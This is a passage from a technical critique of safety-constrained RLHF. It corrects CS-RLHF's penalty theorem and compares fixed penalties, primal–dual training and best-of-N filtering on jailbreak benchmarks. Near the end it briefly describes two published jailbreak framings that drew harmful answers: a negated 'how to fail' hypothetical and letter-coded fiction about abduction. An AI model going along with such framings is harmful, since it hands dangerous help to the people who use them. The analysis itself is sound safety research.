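The repair is easy. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective,

$$\lambda V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_R(\hat\pi)-J_R(\pi^*)\;\le\;2R_{\max},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

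The required penalty depends on the distance between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the original constant is correct. Otherwise the penalty must be twice as large for the theorem to hold. The example shows that no smaller constant is enough, since with $\lambda=1.99$ the violation is 1 and the corrected bound is 1.005.

Correcting the error weakens the result by a factor of two, but the idea still works. The corrected theorem holds for any set of policies, including the set that a particular neural network can represent, as long as at least one policy in the set meets the limit and a best one exists.

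### When a finite penalty removes the violation completely

A bound of $2R_{\max}/\lambda$ suggests that some violation always remains and that only an infinite penalty would remove it. Often the truth is better. Keep the same two responses and raise the limit to $d=0.1$. The penalised score is now

$$2p-1-\lambda\max(p-0.1,\,0).$$

Below $p=0.1$ there is no penalty, so each extra point of harmful probability adds reward. Above it, the penalized objective has slope $2-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Any $\lambda$ above 2 therefore gives exactly 10% harmful responses, with no violation, although at $\lambda=2.5$ the general bound guarantees only that the violation is at most 0.8.

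Optimisation theory calls this an exact penalty. Pandit and colleagues say that their method derives from exact-penalty theory, but the theorem they prove is weaker than the classical result. To state that result, let $F(\pi)=J_R(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)$ be the reward minus the KL charge, and let $\pi^*$ now be the policy with the highest $F$ among those that meet the limit. Suppose there is a number $\lambda^*\ge0$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

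$$F(\pi)-\lambda^*\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)\;\le\;F(\pi^*).$$

This $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier, the price of cost at which no policy gains by going over the limit. The classical theorem says that for every $\lambda>\lambda^*$, the policies that maximise the penalised objective are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. The proof is short. The violation is never smaller than $J_C(\pi)-d$, so the condition gives $F(\pi)\le F(\pi^*)+\lambda^*V(\pi)$, and hence

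$$F(\pi)-\lambda V(\pi)\;\le\;F(\pi^*)-(\lambda-\lambda^*)\,V(\pi).$$

Any policy with a positive violation scores strictly worse than $\pi^*$.

The hard part is knowing that $\lambda^*$ exists and how large it is. If the policy can be any probability distribution, reward and cost are linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, which is the shape the theory needs. The usual remaining requirement is Slater's condition: some policy must have an average cost strictly below $d$. A model that refuses every dangerous request would normally do. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use such a policy to bound the multiplier. If $\bar\pi$ has an average cost of $d-\xi$, putting it into the condition above gives

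$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{F(\pi^*)-F(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, the policy that always gives the safe response is 0.1 below the limit and earns 0.2 less than the constrained optimum. The bound is $0.2/0.1=2$, which equals the true value.

A developer could put measured values into this formula. Suppose a cautious model has an average cost of 0.1 under a limit of 0.4, and the developer can show that no permitted policy beats it by more than 3 points. Then $\lambda^*$ is at most 10, and a penalty of 20 is exact. With worst-case values instead, such as rewards anywhere between −50 and 50 and a limit of 0.5, the formula gives at least $100/0.5=200$, even before adding the KL term.

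Another way to find $\lambda^*$ is to compute it before training. Li and colleagues describe "one-shot" methods that use the fact that, at a fixed multiplier, the best distribution has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. The optimal multiplier is then the $\lambda\ge0$ that minimises

$$\beta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\right),$$

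and a developer can estimate this from the reference model's own answers. The weakness is the exponential. With $\beta=0.1$, two answers whose rewards differ by 10 points get weights that differ by a factor of $e^{100}$, so one lucky sample can decide the estimate.

Exactness can also fail because a neural network can't represent every distribution, and the policies it can represent may leave gaps. Suppose that in the example the network can produce only harmful shares of 0%, 20% or 100%. With $\lambda=3$ these score −1, −0.9 and −1.7, so the optimum is 20%, which breaks the 10% limit even though 3 is above the $\lambda^*$ of 2 for the full set of distributions. For this network, $\lambda$ must be above 4 to make 0% the optimum.

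Exactness fails in a different way when the limit leaves no slack. With $d=0$ and a KL term in the objective, the harmful response keeps some probability at every finite $\lambda$, because the KL divergence rises ever more steeply as that probability approaches zero. This probability is tiny in practice, about 0.005% in the example with $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=3$ and a reference that picks each response half the time.

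### What the cut-off adds to a fixed multiplier

A simpler scheme would charge $\lambda$ for every unit of cost and drop the cut-off at the limit. That gives the objective $J_R(\theta)-\lambda(J_C(\theta)-d)$, which is the Lagrangian with its multiplier held constant. Pandit and colleagues say that a Lagrangian approach cannot achieve a guarantee like theirs. For the violation, this is mistaken. Let $\pi_L$ maximise the simpler objective. Comparing it with $\pi^*$, which has $J_C(\pi^*)\le d$, gives

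$$J_R(\pi_L)-\lambda\bigl(J_C(\pi_L)-d\bigr)\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda\bigl(J_C(\pi^*)-d\bigr)\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging, $J_C(\pi_L)-d\le2R_{\max}/\lambda$, the same bound as before.

The cut-off never makes the optimum safer. The penalised score of any policy is the smaller of its reward and its score on the simpler objective. If $\pi_L$ exceeds the limit, its penalised score equals its score on the simpler objective. No other policy has a higher score on the simpler objective, so none has a higher penalised score, and $\pi_L$ also maximises the penalised objective. Whenever a fixed multiplier is too small to enforce the limit, a fixed penalty of the same size is therefore also maximised by that violating policy.

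Without the cut-off, training keeps giving up reward to lower the cost even after the policy has met the limit. In the two-response example, the share of harmful responses jumps from 100% to 0% as $\lambda$ passes 2, and at exactly 2 every share scores the same, so no value of $\lambda$ singles out the 10% that the limit allows. The KL term smooths the jump but leaves it steep. The table shows the optimal share of harmful responses for $d=0.1$. The last two columns use $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that picks each response half the time.

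| $\lambda$ | Cut-off, no KL charge | No cut-off, no KL charge | Cut-off, KL charge | No cut-off, KL charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| 2.1 | 10% | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 0% | 10% | nearly 0% |

With the KL charge, the optimal multiplier is about 2.22. A fixed multiplier reaches 10% only when set to that value, while a fixed penalty reaches it at any higher value. This is an advantage for a developer who wants as much helpfulness as the limit allows. It matters little to someone judging a safety certificate, because the version without the cut-off has an equal or lower cost in every row of the table.

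### Adding the KL charge and imperfect training

The theorem leaves out the KL charge, although CS-RLHF trains with one. It also describes a perfect optimum, and training a large network never reaches one. Suppose training stops with a penalised score that is $\eta$ below the best possible. The trained policy $\pi$ then scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, minus $\eta$. Moving the terms around and dropping the trained policy's own KL charge, which can only help, gives

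$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\eta}{\lambda},$$

where the divergence is an average over prompts. Any policy that meets the limit can take the place of $\pi^*$ here, so it makes sense to choose one close to the reference.

The KL term is usually small. Suppose that on every prompt, at least 1% of the time, the reference gives an answer with a cost of at most $d$. Keeping only those answers yields a policy that meets the limit, with a divergence of at most $\log 100\approx4.6$. At $\beta=0.1$, this adds at most 0.46 to the numerator.

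Another term in CS-RLHF could matter more. Pandit and colleagues add the prediction loss on the earlier fine-tuning data, with a weight of 16, to stop the model forgetting that training. If $\pi^*$ has a loss of 1 on this data, the numerator can grow by up to 16. At $\lambda=20$, that adds up to 0.8 to the bound, while the cost being bounded never exceeds 1.

The shortfall $\eta$ is the worst of the terms, because nobody can compute it for a language model without knowing the best achievable score. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't eliminate it. If a trained policy has a violation $v$ and does no better than $\pi^*$ before the penalty, it falls at least $\lambda v$ short of the best score. Then $\eta/\lambda$ is at least $v$, so the bound is no smaller than the violation that remains after training.

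If $\lambda^*$ is known, a much better bound is available. The argument for exact penalties gives

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{\lambda-\lambda^*}$$

for any $\lambda>\lambda^*$. The range of the rewards has dropped out. With $\lambda=20$, $\lambda^*=5$ and $\eta=0.3$, the violation is at most 0.02. This version is the one to aim for in a certificate, but it still needs a number for $\eta$.

### What the published settings prove

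Pandit and colleagues train with $\lambda=20$. They don't report $R_{\max}$ and say that their algorithm doesn't use it. Their closest setting is a score clip of 50, which presumably keeps reward scores between −50 and 50, so 50 can stand in for $R_{\max}$.

The original theorem then gives $\varepsilon=50/20=2.5$, and the corrected version gives 5. Both bounds are vacuous, because with costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.4, the violation cannot exceed 0.6. To prove a violation of at most 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be 5,000 by the original theorem and 10,000 by the corrected one.

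The real rewards may span much less than the clip allows. Indirect evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who used a Safe RLHF reward model to score one of their methods at four cost limits. The average scores ran from −12.3 to 1.7, so the individual scores must span at least 14 points. CS-RLHF keeps the reward-model setup of Safe RLHF, and if its reward model has a similar scale, the corrected bound is at least $14/20=0.7$, which is still vacuous. A guarantee of 0.05 at $\lambda=20$ would need all rewards to fall within one point of each other.

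The strength of the penalty depends as much on the scale of the rewards as on $\lambda$. When the objective has no KL term, dividing every reward by 100 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\lambda$ by 100. If a paper reports $\lambda=20$ without the reward range, readers can't tell how strong the penalty is.

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the required $\lambda$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and say that in practice they use a moderate value and rely on experiments to show that it is enough. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but the word "certifiable" depends on a theorem whose conditions the training run doesn't meet at any useful $\varepsilon$.

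The theorem is more useful for choosing $\lambda$ before training than for bounding the violation afterwards. Replacing $2R_{\max}$ with the measured difference in reward between the trained policy and some policy that meets the limit could tighten the bound. But measuring the trained policy's reward requires sampling its answers, and the cost model can score those same answers to estimate the violation directly. The exact version of the theorem is the better guide for choosing $\lambda$ because it gives a definite value to exceed.

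### The case for primal–dual methods

The other objection to Lagrangian methods applies when the multiplier changes during training, as in Safe RLHF. Methods that do this are called primal–dual because they update both the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). Pandit and colleagues argue that such methods guarantee feasibility only on average over the successive versions of the policy, known as iterates, and that nobody can average the weights of a large model.

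The two-response example illustrates this concern. Assume there is no KL penalty, $d=0.1$, and the policy jumps to its optimum each time the multiplier changes. When the multiplier is below 2, every response is harmful, and the multiplier rises by 0.9 times its step size. When it is above 2, every response is safe, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 times its step size. Training therefore settles into a cycle of one harmful version followed by nine safe ones. The harmful rate averages 10% across versions, exactly the limit, but a developer who stops training at the harmful version ships a model that always gives the harmful answer.

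(They also say that a Lagrangian method has to tune its multiplier separately for each prompt. That would be true of a separate limit for each prompt, but an average over all prompts is a single constraint with a single multiplier.)

Instead of averaging the weights, an operator can keep all the versions and pick one at random for each query. The average cost of this mixture is the average of the versions' costs. The October 2025 primal–dual method of Du and colleagues, which returns a policy drawn uniformly from its $K$ iterates, has a guarantee of this kind. Drawing a new policy for each query requires storing $K$ models. Deploying a single draw avoids this, but in the example it leaves a 10% chance of deploying the harmful version.

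Their theorem bounds both the lost reward and the violation, with high probability. If the multiplier starts at $\rho$, an upper bound on $\lambda^*$ that the method needs in advance, the violation is at most a constant times

$$\frac{2C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{B}{\rho}.$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a cost, and $B$ collects the estimation errors. Ignoring the unstated constant, the first term is 20% of $C_{\max}$ after 100 rounds, and getting it down to 1% takes 40,000 rounds, each of which requires training a policy. The theorem also assumes Slater's condition, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and policies that range over all distributions with bounded rewards and costs. Du and colleagues leave neural-network policies to future work.

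The assumption about $\rho$ weakens the case for primal–dual methods. If a developer knows an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, any fixed penalty above that bound is exact, so there is no need to update the multiplier. In practice, Du and colleagues tune $\rho$.

The method they tested also differs from the one they analysed. The implementation drops the restrictions on the policy search that the proof uses. One version holds the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version starts from a model trained with the multiplier at 2, takes its costs from an existing cost model instead of new human judgments, and runs for 20 steps. The cost limit was 1.495, but this version's average cost on the test prompts was about 3.05. A different cost model produced that score, so it doesn't show that the method exceeded its own limit, though it gives little evidence that the method stayed within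 it.

Li and colleagues (February 2026) set out to prove convergence for the last iterate, which is the one developers deploy. They start with why ordinary updates can fail. In the simplest problem of this type, one variable is adjusted to raise the product $xy$ and the other to lower it. The solution is at zero, but each simultaneous step moves the pair around it and slightly outwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or roughly 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

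Their remedy is known as optimism. In each round the algorithm first takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, and then takes the real step from the original position, using the trial values to anticipate where the other variable is heading. This damps the rotation. For policies that can be any distribution, Li and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+(\lambda^*-\lambda_t)^2\;\le\;A\,q^{\,t-1}$$

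for constants $A$ and $q<1$, so the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. This does bound the final model's violation. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is down to 0.0002, the average cost is within 0.01 of that of $\pi^*$.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some $p_{\min}>0$. The last assumption becomes important when the theorem is extended to neural networks. In that case the policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of the neighbourhood includes a term proportional to the error of each update divided by $p_{\min}^2$. There are $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-45}$, and each update's error would have to be around $10^{-90}$ or less for the bound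 to be informative. As a certificate for a language model, the bound is no better than the fixed-penalty theorem at $\lambda=20$.

The proof still answers the objection in principle, and ordinary primal–dual training may be less fragile than the objection implies. Li and colleagues illustrate the failure with an example that has two responses, a 30% limit on the less safe one, $\beta=0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6. The ordinary method keeps oscillating in this example, while the optimistic one converges. However, the KL term damps the oscillation if the steps are small enough. Linearising the updates around the solution shows that the ordinary method also converges from nearby once both step sizes are below about 0.24.

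A fixed penalty can have this problem too. In the same example, any $\lambda$ above 1 is exact. But with $\lambda=2$ and the kind of natural-gradient steps that Li and colleagues analyse, at a step size of 0.6, the share of less safe responses ends up alternating between about 24% and 37%. The penalty applies only above the limit, and the policy overshoots in both directions. Smaller steps shrink the swings, as they do for primal–dual methods. The fixed-penalty theorem doesn't cover these swings because it concerns only the optimum, not how training gets there.

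In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B against the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and left the policy update in its standard form. To make the ordinary method unstable, they used a policy learning rate about five times the one that Du and colleagues list for the third-round Safe RLHF model, and a multiplier step about twelve times as large. Under those conditions, the optimistic version met the cost limit and the ordinary one ended up less safe. This is decent evidence that the optimistic correction protects against badly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary run, or over a fixed penalty, which they did not test.

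## Training with the penalty and selecting answers afterwards

The fixed-penalty theorem describes an ideal policy that nobody can compute directly. Pandit and colleagues approximate it by training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses, but they fix the multiplier $\lambda$ at 20 instead of letting it change during training. A developer can also apply the penalty after training by generating several answers to a prompt and returning the one with the best penalised score.

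### The training loop

At each step, the policy generates one answer to each prompt in a small batch. The reward and cost models score the finished answers, and a KL penalty for each token is subtracted from the reward. Two more networks, called critics, predict the reward and the cost. An answer's advantage is its score minus the predicted score, written $A^r$ for reward and $A^c$ for cost.

PPO makes tokens with a high reward advantage more likely, but only by a limited amount per step. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the reward loss is

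$$L_R=-\mathbb E\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A^r,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A^r\bigr)\bigr],$$

where the clip holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, raising it further doesn't lower the loss.

A second loss, $L_C$, pushes the cost down, and a switch turns it on only when the batch's mean cost $\bar c$ exceeds the limit. The full loss is

$$L=L_R+\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{\bar c>d\}\,L_C+16\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}},$$

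where $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the prediction loss on the earlier fine-tuning data. Safe RLHF divides its combined signal by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the total weight on reward and cost at 1. CS-RLHF doesn't, so the total weight jumps from 1 to 21 whenever the switch turns on.

A reimplementation that follows the paper's detailed equations would give $L_C$ the wrong sign. They define it in the same form as $L_R$, so minimising the total loss would raise the cost. This is presumably a slip, because the gradient formula in the main text has the right sign. The printed Safe RLHF equations of Dai and colleagues subtract the term instead, which corrects the direction but reverses the clip. A step can then cut a harmful token's probability by far more than 20%, and if that probability has risen by more than 20%, the corrective signal vanishes. Negating the cost advantage before clipping fixes both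 problems.

### What separates the loop from the theorem

The theorem concerns the best available policy, but gradient training finds, at best, a policy that small changes can't improve, and there may be much better ones. The CS-RLHF run lasted one pass through the prompts with a falling learning rate, so it may have stopped before reaching even a local optimum. PPO also clips its objective, which makes the gradient differ from the true one once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%.

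The most interesting gap is the switch, which depends on a random batch. The enforcement is deterministic, as Pandit and colleagues call it, only once the batch is known. Their settings list four prompts per device, and they trained on four GPUs, so the mean covers 4 answers, or 16 if the devices pool their costs. If each cost is 0 or 1 and the true average is 0.4, the batch mean has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/4}\approx0.24$ with 4 answers and 0.12 with 16.

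With a limit of 0.4 and four answers per batch, the switch turns on when at least two answers are unsafe. It turns on in 18% of batches for a policy that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time, well within the limit, and stays off in 18% of batches for a policy that gives them 60% of the time, far over the limit.

The noise changes the share of harmful answers at which training settles. In the two-response example from the discussion of the theorem, the harmful answer earns 2 points more than the safe one. With the limit set at 0.4, any $\lambda$ above 2 should give exactly 40% harmful answers. The results differ if training follows the average gradient of the noisy version, without a KL penalty or clipping, and the critic predicts the policy's true average cost. At $\lambda=20$, the harmful share then settles at about 4% with four answers per batch and about 24% with sixteen. At $\lambda=2.5$,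 it settles at about 65% with four and 51% with sixteen.

When cost estimates are noisy, a large penalty makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires, because it outweighs the reward even when applied only occasionally. A penalty only slightly above the theoretical minimum leaves the policy over the limit, because it is switched off too often. Larger batches or a running average of the cost would bring training closer to what the theorem describes.

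### Which limit the training enforced

The CS-RLHF settings table lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but no policy's average cost can be negative, so it is unclear which limit the training enforced.

The paper's formula for the switch subtracts $d$ from the cost. With $d=-0.4$, every batch exceeds the limit, so the switch never turns off. CS-RLHF would then be ordinary training with a constant weight of 20 on cost, much like the constant-weight runs that Dai and colleagues found worse than their moving multiplier. Its experiments would provide no evidence about the cut-off, and the theorem wouldn't apply, since it assumes that some policy meets the limit.

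The more charitable reading is that $d$ follows the reversed sign convention of the Safe RLHF formula. The limits are then 0.4 and 0.5, and the switch works as described. But the Safe RLHF settings table counts against this reading, because it labels the row "threshold (−d)", so the printed number is the limit itself. That makes sense for Safe RLHF, whose costs can be negative. If Pandit and colleagues copied that row and shortened its label, then −0.4 is the limit and the switch was always on.

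The cost model rejected only about 10% of the trained policy's answers on 1,000 test prompts, which suggests an average cost far below 0.4. Either a penalty that never turned off or a noisy switch with $\lambda=20$ would have this effect. A developer who wants to cite the theorem should record how often the switch is on during training, to tell the two apart.

### Varying the penalty

Pandit and colleagues compared a $\lambda$ that varied between 3 and 10 with a constant $\lambda$ of 30. With the smaller values, nearly half of the formerly unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts moved below a cost of 0.5. With 30, every plotted answer scored as safe, including those to jailbreak prompts, but many had low rewards. They used 20 in their main experiments as a compromise.

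They blame the weaker result on the instability of a moving multiplier. The comparison changes both the size of $\lambda$ and whether it moves, so it can't show which of them mattered. The cost model used to train the policies also scored these answers, so "safe" here means safe according to that model.

The run at 30 also suggests that the penalty probably stayed on when the average cost was well below 0.4. If it had switched off at 0.4, training would have put little pressure on the model to make every answer safe.

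### Separating the penalty from the cost model

CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the training objective, so comparing it only with Safe RLHF can't show which change helped. Pandit and colleagues therefore trained policies with all four combinations of cost model and objective. They tested the policies on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that they describe as 200 jailbreak prompts in ten categories. Each policy answered each prompt once. Human evaluators and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, judged the answers.

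| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty alone raises the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points, and the new cost model alone raises it by 14. Together they raise it by 34.5 points, ten more than the sum of their separate effects. The pattern was the same in a similar test on prompts from the team's own evaluation set, where 64.0% of responses were safe with neither change, 70.3% with the penalty, 75.3% with the new cost model and 93.6% with both. Lenient judging is unlikely to explain the effect, because people and WildGuard agreed in their ratings.

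This is the best evidence in the paper that the method works, and the improvement over the baseline is too large to be sampling noise. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from training with the penalty and how much comes from selecting answers afterwards.

- The old cost model's scores run from roughly −20 to 20, and the new one's from 0 to 1. The same $\lambda$ of 20 is a far heavier charge on the old scale, and a limit of −0.4 is reachable there. In the other mixed run, a limit of 0 or below would be out of reach for the new cost model, so the multiplier would keep rising. The paper lists no separate settings for the mixed runs.
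- No run used a constant weight without the cut-off. In theory the cut-off never makes the optimum safer, so the gain from the "fixed penalty" could come from a heavier or steadier weight on cost. A fifth run could have tested this.
- The benchmark isn't entirely new to the cost model. The team's dataset includes 200 jailbreak prompts that they wrote on principles similar to those of JailbreakBench.

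The improvement was also uneven across categories. Unsafe answers about malware and hacking fell from 12 of 20 to 2, but for economic harm both methods gave 2 unsafe answers out of 20. In a small test of attacks spread over several turns, CS-RLHF failed in two of five dialogues and Safe RLHF in three. Five dialogues are too few to show whether the training helped. A limit on average cost over single prompts gives no protection against such attacks.

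### A rival method and the published failures

CS-RLHF does less well against SACPO, which trains on preference data in successive steps, using direct preference optimization instead of PPO. On 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues count 919 safe answers from CS-RLHF and 922 from SACPO. CS-RLHF gave more helpful answers (987 against 930) and more answers that were both safe and helpful (827 against 783). In human comparisons of harmlessness, CS-RLHF won 554 times, lost 509 times and tied 109 times.

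They also report that CS-RLHF had the better penalised score on 901 of the prompts. That score favours CS-RLHF because it uses the same cost model and $\lambda$ used to train it. It is fairer to conclude that the two methods are about equally safe and CS-RLHF is somewhat more helpful. High safety on these prompts evidently doesn't depend on a fixed penalty.

The 919 safe answers are 78.4% of the total, well below the 93.6% in the four-way test, even though both sets of prompts come from the team's evaluation data. Different judges or a different mix of jailbreak prompts could explain the gap. Anyone citing either figure in a certificate would have to specify the prompts and the judge.

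Pandit and colleagues also publish two of their policy's failures. In one, a user asks hypothetically which steps someone would *not* follow if they wanted to fail at disabling a tracking device. In the other, letters stand for a child, an abduction and a location in a fictional world. The policy answered both with harmful content. The cost model correctly scored these answers as harmful, at 0.92 and 0.89, so the error was in the policy. Training against a cost model lowers the average cost but doesn't remove every answer that the cost model would reject. Checking the cost of each answer before showing it to the user would have stopped both.

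### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection draws $N$ answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the winner. Pandit and colleagues use the score

$$u(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\max\bigl(c(x,y)-d,\,0\bigr).$$

This selection rule penalizes each answer for the amount by which its own cost exceeds $d$, as rectified policy optimization does in training. The claimed guarantee is that if at least one candidate has a cost of at most $d$, and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the chosen answer's cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$.

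The printed proof repeats the main theorem's mistake about negative rewards, and the same correction works. Let $y_j$ be a candidate within the limit and $\hat y$ the winner. If $\hat y$ exceeds the limit, it must still score at least as well as $y_j$, which pays no penalty. Therefore

$$\lambda\,\bigl(c(x,\hat y)-d\bigr)\;\le\;r(x,\hat y)-r(x,y_j)\;\le\;2R_{\max},$$

and the excess is at most $2R_{\max}/\lambda$.

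With realistic rewards, this penalty can be too small to prevent the method from choosing a harmful answer. Let $\lambda=20$ and $d=0.4$, and suppose one candidate has a reward of −5 and a cost of 0.3, while a second, harmful candidate has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.9. The method returns the second candidate because its score after a penalty of 10 is −2, which is higher than −5.

A fixed multiplier without the cut-off gives the same guarantee, as it does in training, although Pandit and colleagues say otherwise. If answers are scored by $r-\lambda c$, the cost of the highest-scoring answer is at most $c(x,y_j)+2R_{\max}/\lambda$. Since $c(x,y_j)\le d$, this is at most $d+2R_{\max}/\lambda$.

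The theorem about training requires an optimum that nobody can find, whereas the corollary requires picking the best of ten scores, which is trivial. The corollary also requires at least one of the ten answers to meet the limit. If each sampled answer has a 50% chance of meeting it, at least one of ten will do so 99.9% of the time. On a jailbreak prompt where each answer has only a 1% chance, that probability falls below 10%, so the condition is most likely to fail on the prompts where safety matters most.

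The bound also covers only the learned cost, and selection can make errors in that cost more harmful. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are harmful, pass the cost model and have the highest rewards. A single draw returns one of them 1% of the time, but the best of 10 draws is one of them 9.6% of the time, and the best of 100 is one 63% of the time. Selection can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was before, so if harmful answers that pass the cost model make up a share $q$ of single draws, they make up at most $Nq$ of the selected answers. For the CS-RLHF policy, $q$ was 5.6% in the human review, so the upper limit at $N=10$ is 56%, far too high for a certificate. Human review of the selected answers would give a much tighter figure.

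To reduce this risk, Pandit and colleagues also analyse a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Their bound on how much score this rule loses is proportional to $R_{\max}+\lambda C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost. That sum is 70 if we use the reward clip of 50 as $R_{\max}$. The bound's main term also does not shrink to zero as $N$ grows, at least as printed, so the bound offers little assurance about a real system.

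The experiment used 80 prompts with ten candidate answers each, and one human expert judged the selected answers. For CS-RLHF, 76 selected answers were safe, and 73 of those were also helpful. For Safe RLHF, 49 were safe, and 44 of those were also helpful.

CS-RLHF's answers were safe much more often than Safe RLHF's, but selection seems to add little. On the same team's evaluation prompts, single answers from CS-RLHF were safe 93.6% of the time, against 95% (76 of 80) after selection. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 64.0% and 61%. If 64% of Safe RLHF's answers to *every* prompt were safe, ten draws would almost always include a safe one, and a good cost model would find it. So either the unsafe answers were concentrated on certain prompts, or the scores used for selection were poor. The paper doesn't specify which cost model scored the Safe RLHF candidates. Comparing one draw with ten on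 the same 80 prompts would have measured the benefit of selection directly.

### Replacing the penalty with a filter

A developer with enough compute to draw several answers doesn't need $\lambda$. The system can discard every candidate whose cost exceeds $d$ and return the most helpful of the rest, or a fixed refusal if none remain. As long as the refusal costs at most $d$, every answer that a user sees is within the limit with probability one ("almost surely"). The size of the rewards doesn't affect this guarantee, and the chance of finding a safe candidate affects only how often users get a refusal.

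In theory, this guarantee is much stronger than the training theorem's, because it covers every response to every prompt, including jailbreaks, while the theorem covers an average over typical prompts. But it depends entirely on the cost model's accuracy. In the human review, about 6% of the CS-RLHF answers that the cost model accepted were unsafe, and even a perfectly enforced filter would have let those through.

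### Calibrating the price for a frozen model

Filtering suits a developer who wants a limit on each answer. For a limit on the average, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (July 2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, score candidates by $r-\lambda c$, with no cut-off. They estimate the multiplier $\lambda$ from the reference model's answers, without training the language model further.

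The method finds the optimal multiplier by minimizing a function of one variable, $\lambda$. The function's slope at any $\lambda$ equals the cost limit minus the average cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$. This average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the optimal value. The experiment used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

Their main theorem bounds the error in the estimated $\lambda$ with high probability. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, and that the formula has a single minimum inside the search interval and curves upwards by at least a known amount. The error includes a term for having only $K$ answers per prompt:

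$$\frac{C}{\sqrt K}\left(q+\frac{q^2}{2}\right),\qquad q=e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the largest magnitudes of the reward and cost, and $\Lambda$ is the upper end of the search interval. Even with small values such as $R=C=\beta=1$ and $\Lambda=2$, $q$ is about 403. Reducing this term to 0.1 then requires roughly $7\times10^{11}$ answers per prompt, so the theorem guarantees nothing at $K=20$.

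It also bounds the wrong quantity for a safety certificate. The formula describes a policy that reweights every possible answer, whereas the deployed system picks the best of 20. Chittepu and colleagues treat the two as matching exactly, but their own measurements show a small gap. With a limit of −4, the selected answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had an average cost of −4.13, where an exact match would have given −4. The gap was on the safe side at every limit they could meet, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it always will be.

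The same experiment shows that selection can do little when the underlying model lacks safe answers. With no penalty on cost, the best of 20 answers had an average cost of −3.50. Reaching −4 required a $\lambda$ of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7 and −4.5 required 17.4. For −5, the method reported that no value would work. A steep rise in $\lambda$ is a sign that the limit is close to the lowest average cost that selection can reach with this model, and that meeting a stricter limit will require training or a filter with refusals.

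Chittepu and colleagues also used the calibrated score in methods that steer the choice of each token as the model writes. These methods have to judge unfinished answers, and an exact rule would require averaging over all possible continuations, so the researchers claim only a heuristic. The strongest of these methods, CD-Q, trains a network to predict the final score from a fragment. A weaker one applies a scorer for complete answers to fragments. In the test on Llama, as measured by automatic reward scores, all of these methods were less helpful than the plain fine-tuned model.

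On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, selection with the calibrated $\lambda$ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the answer-time methods, as scored by reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF team. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

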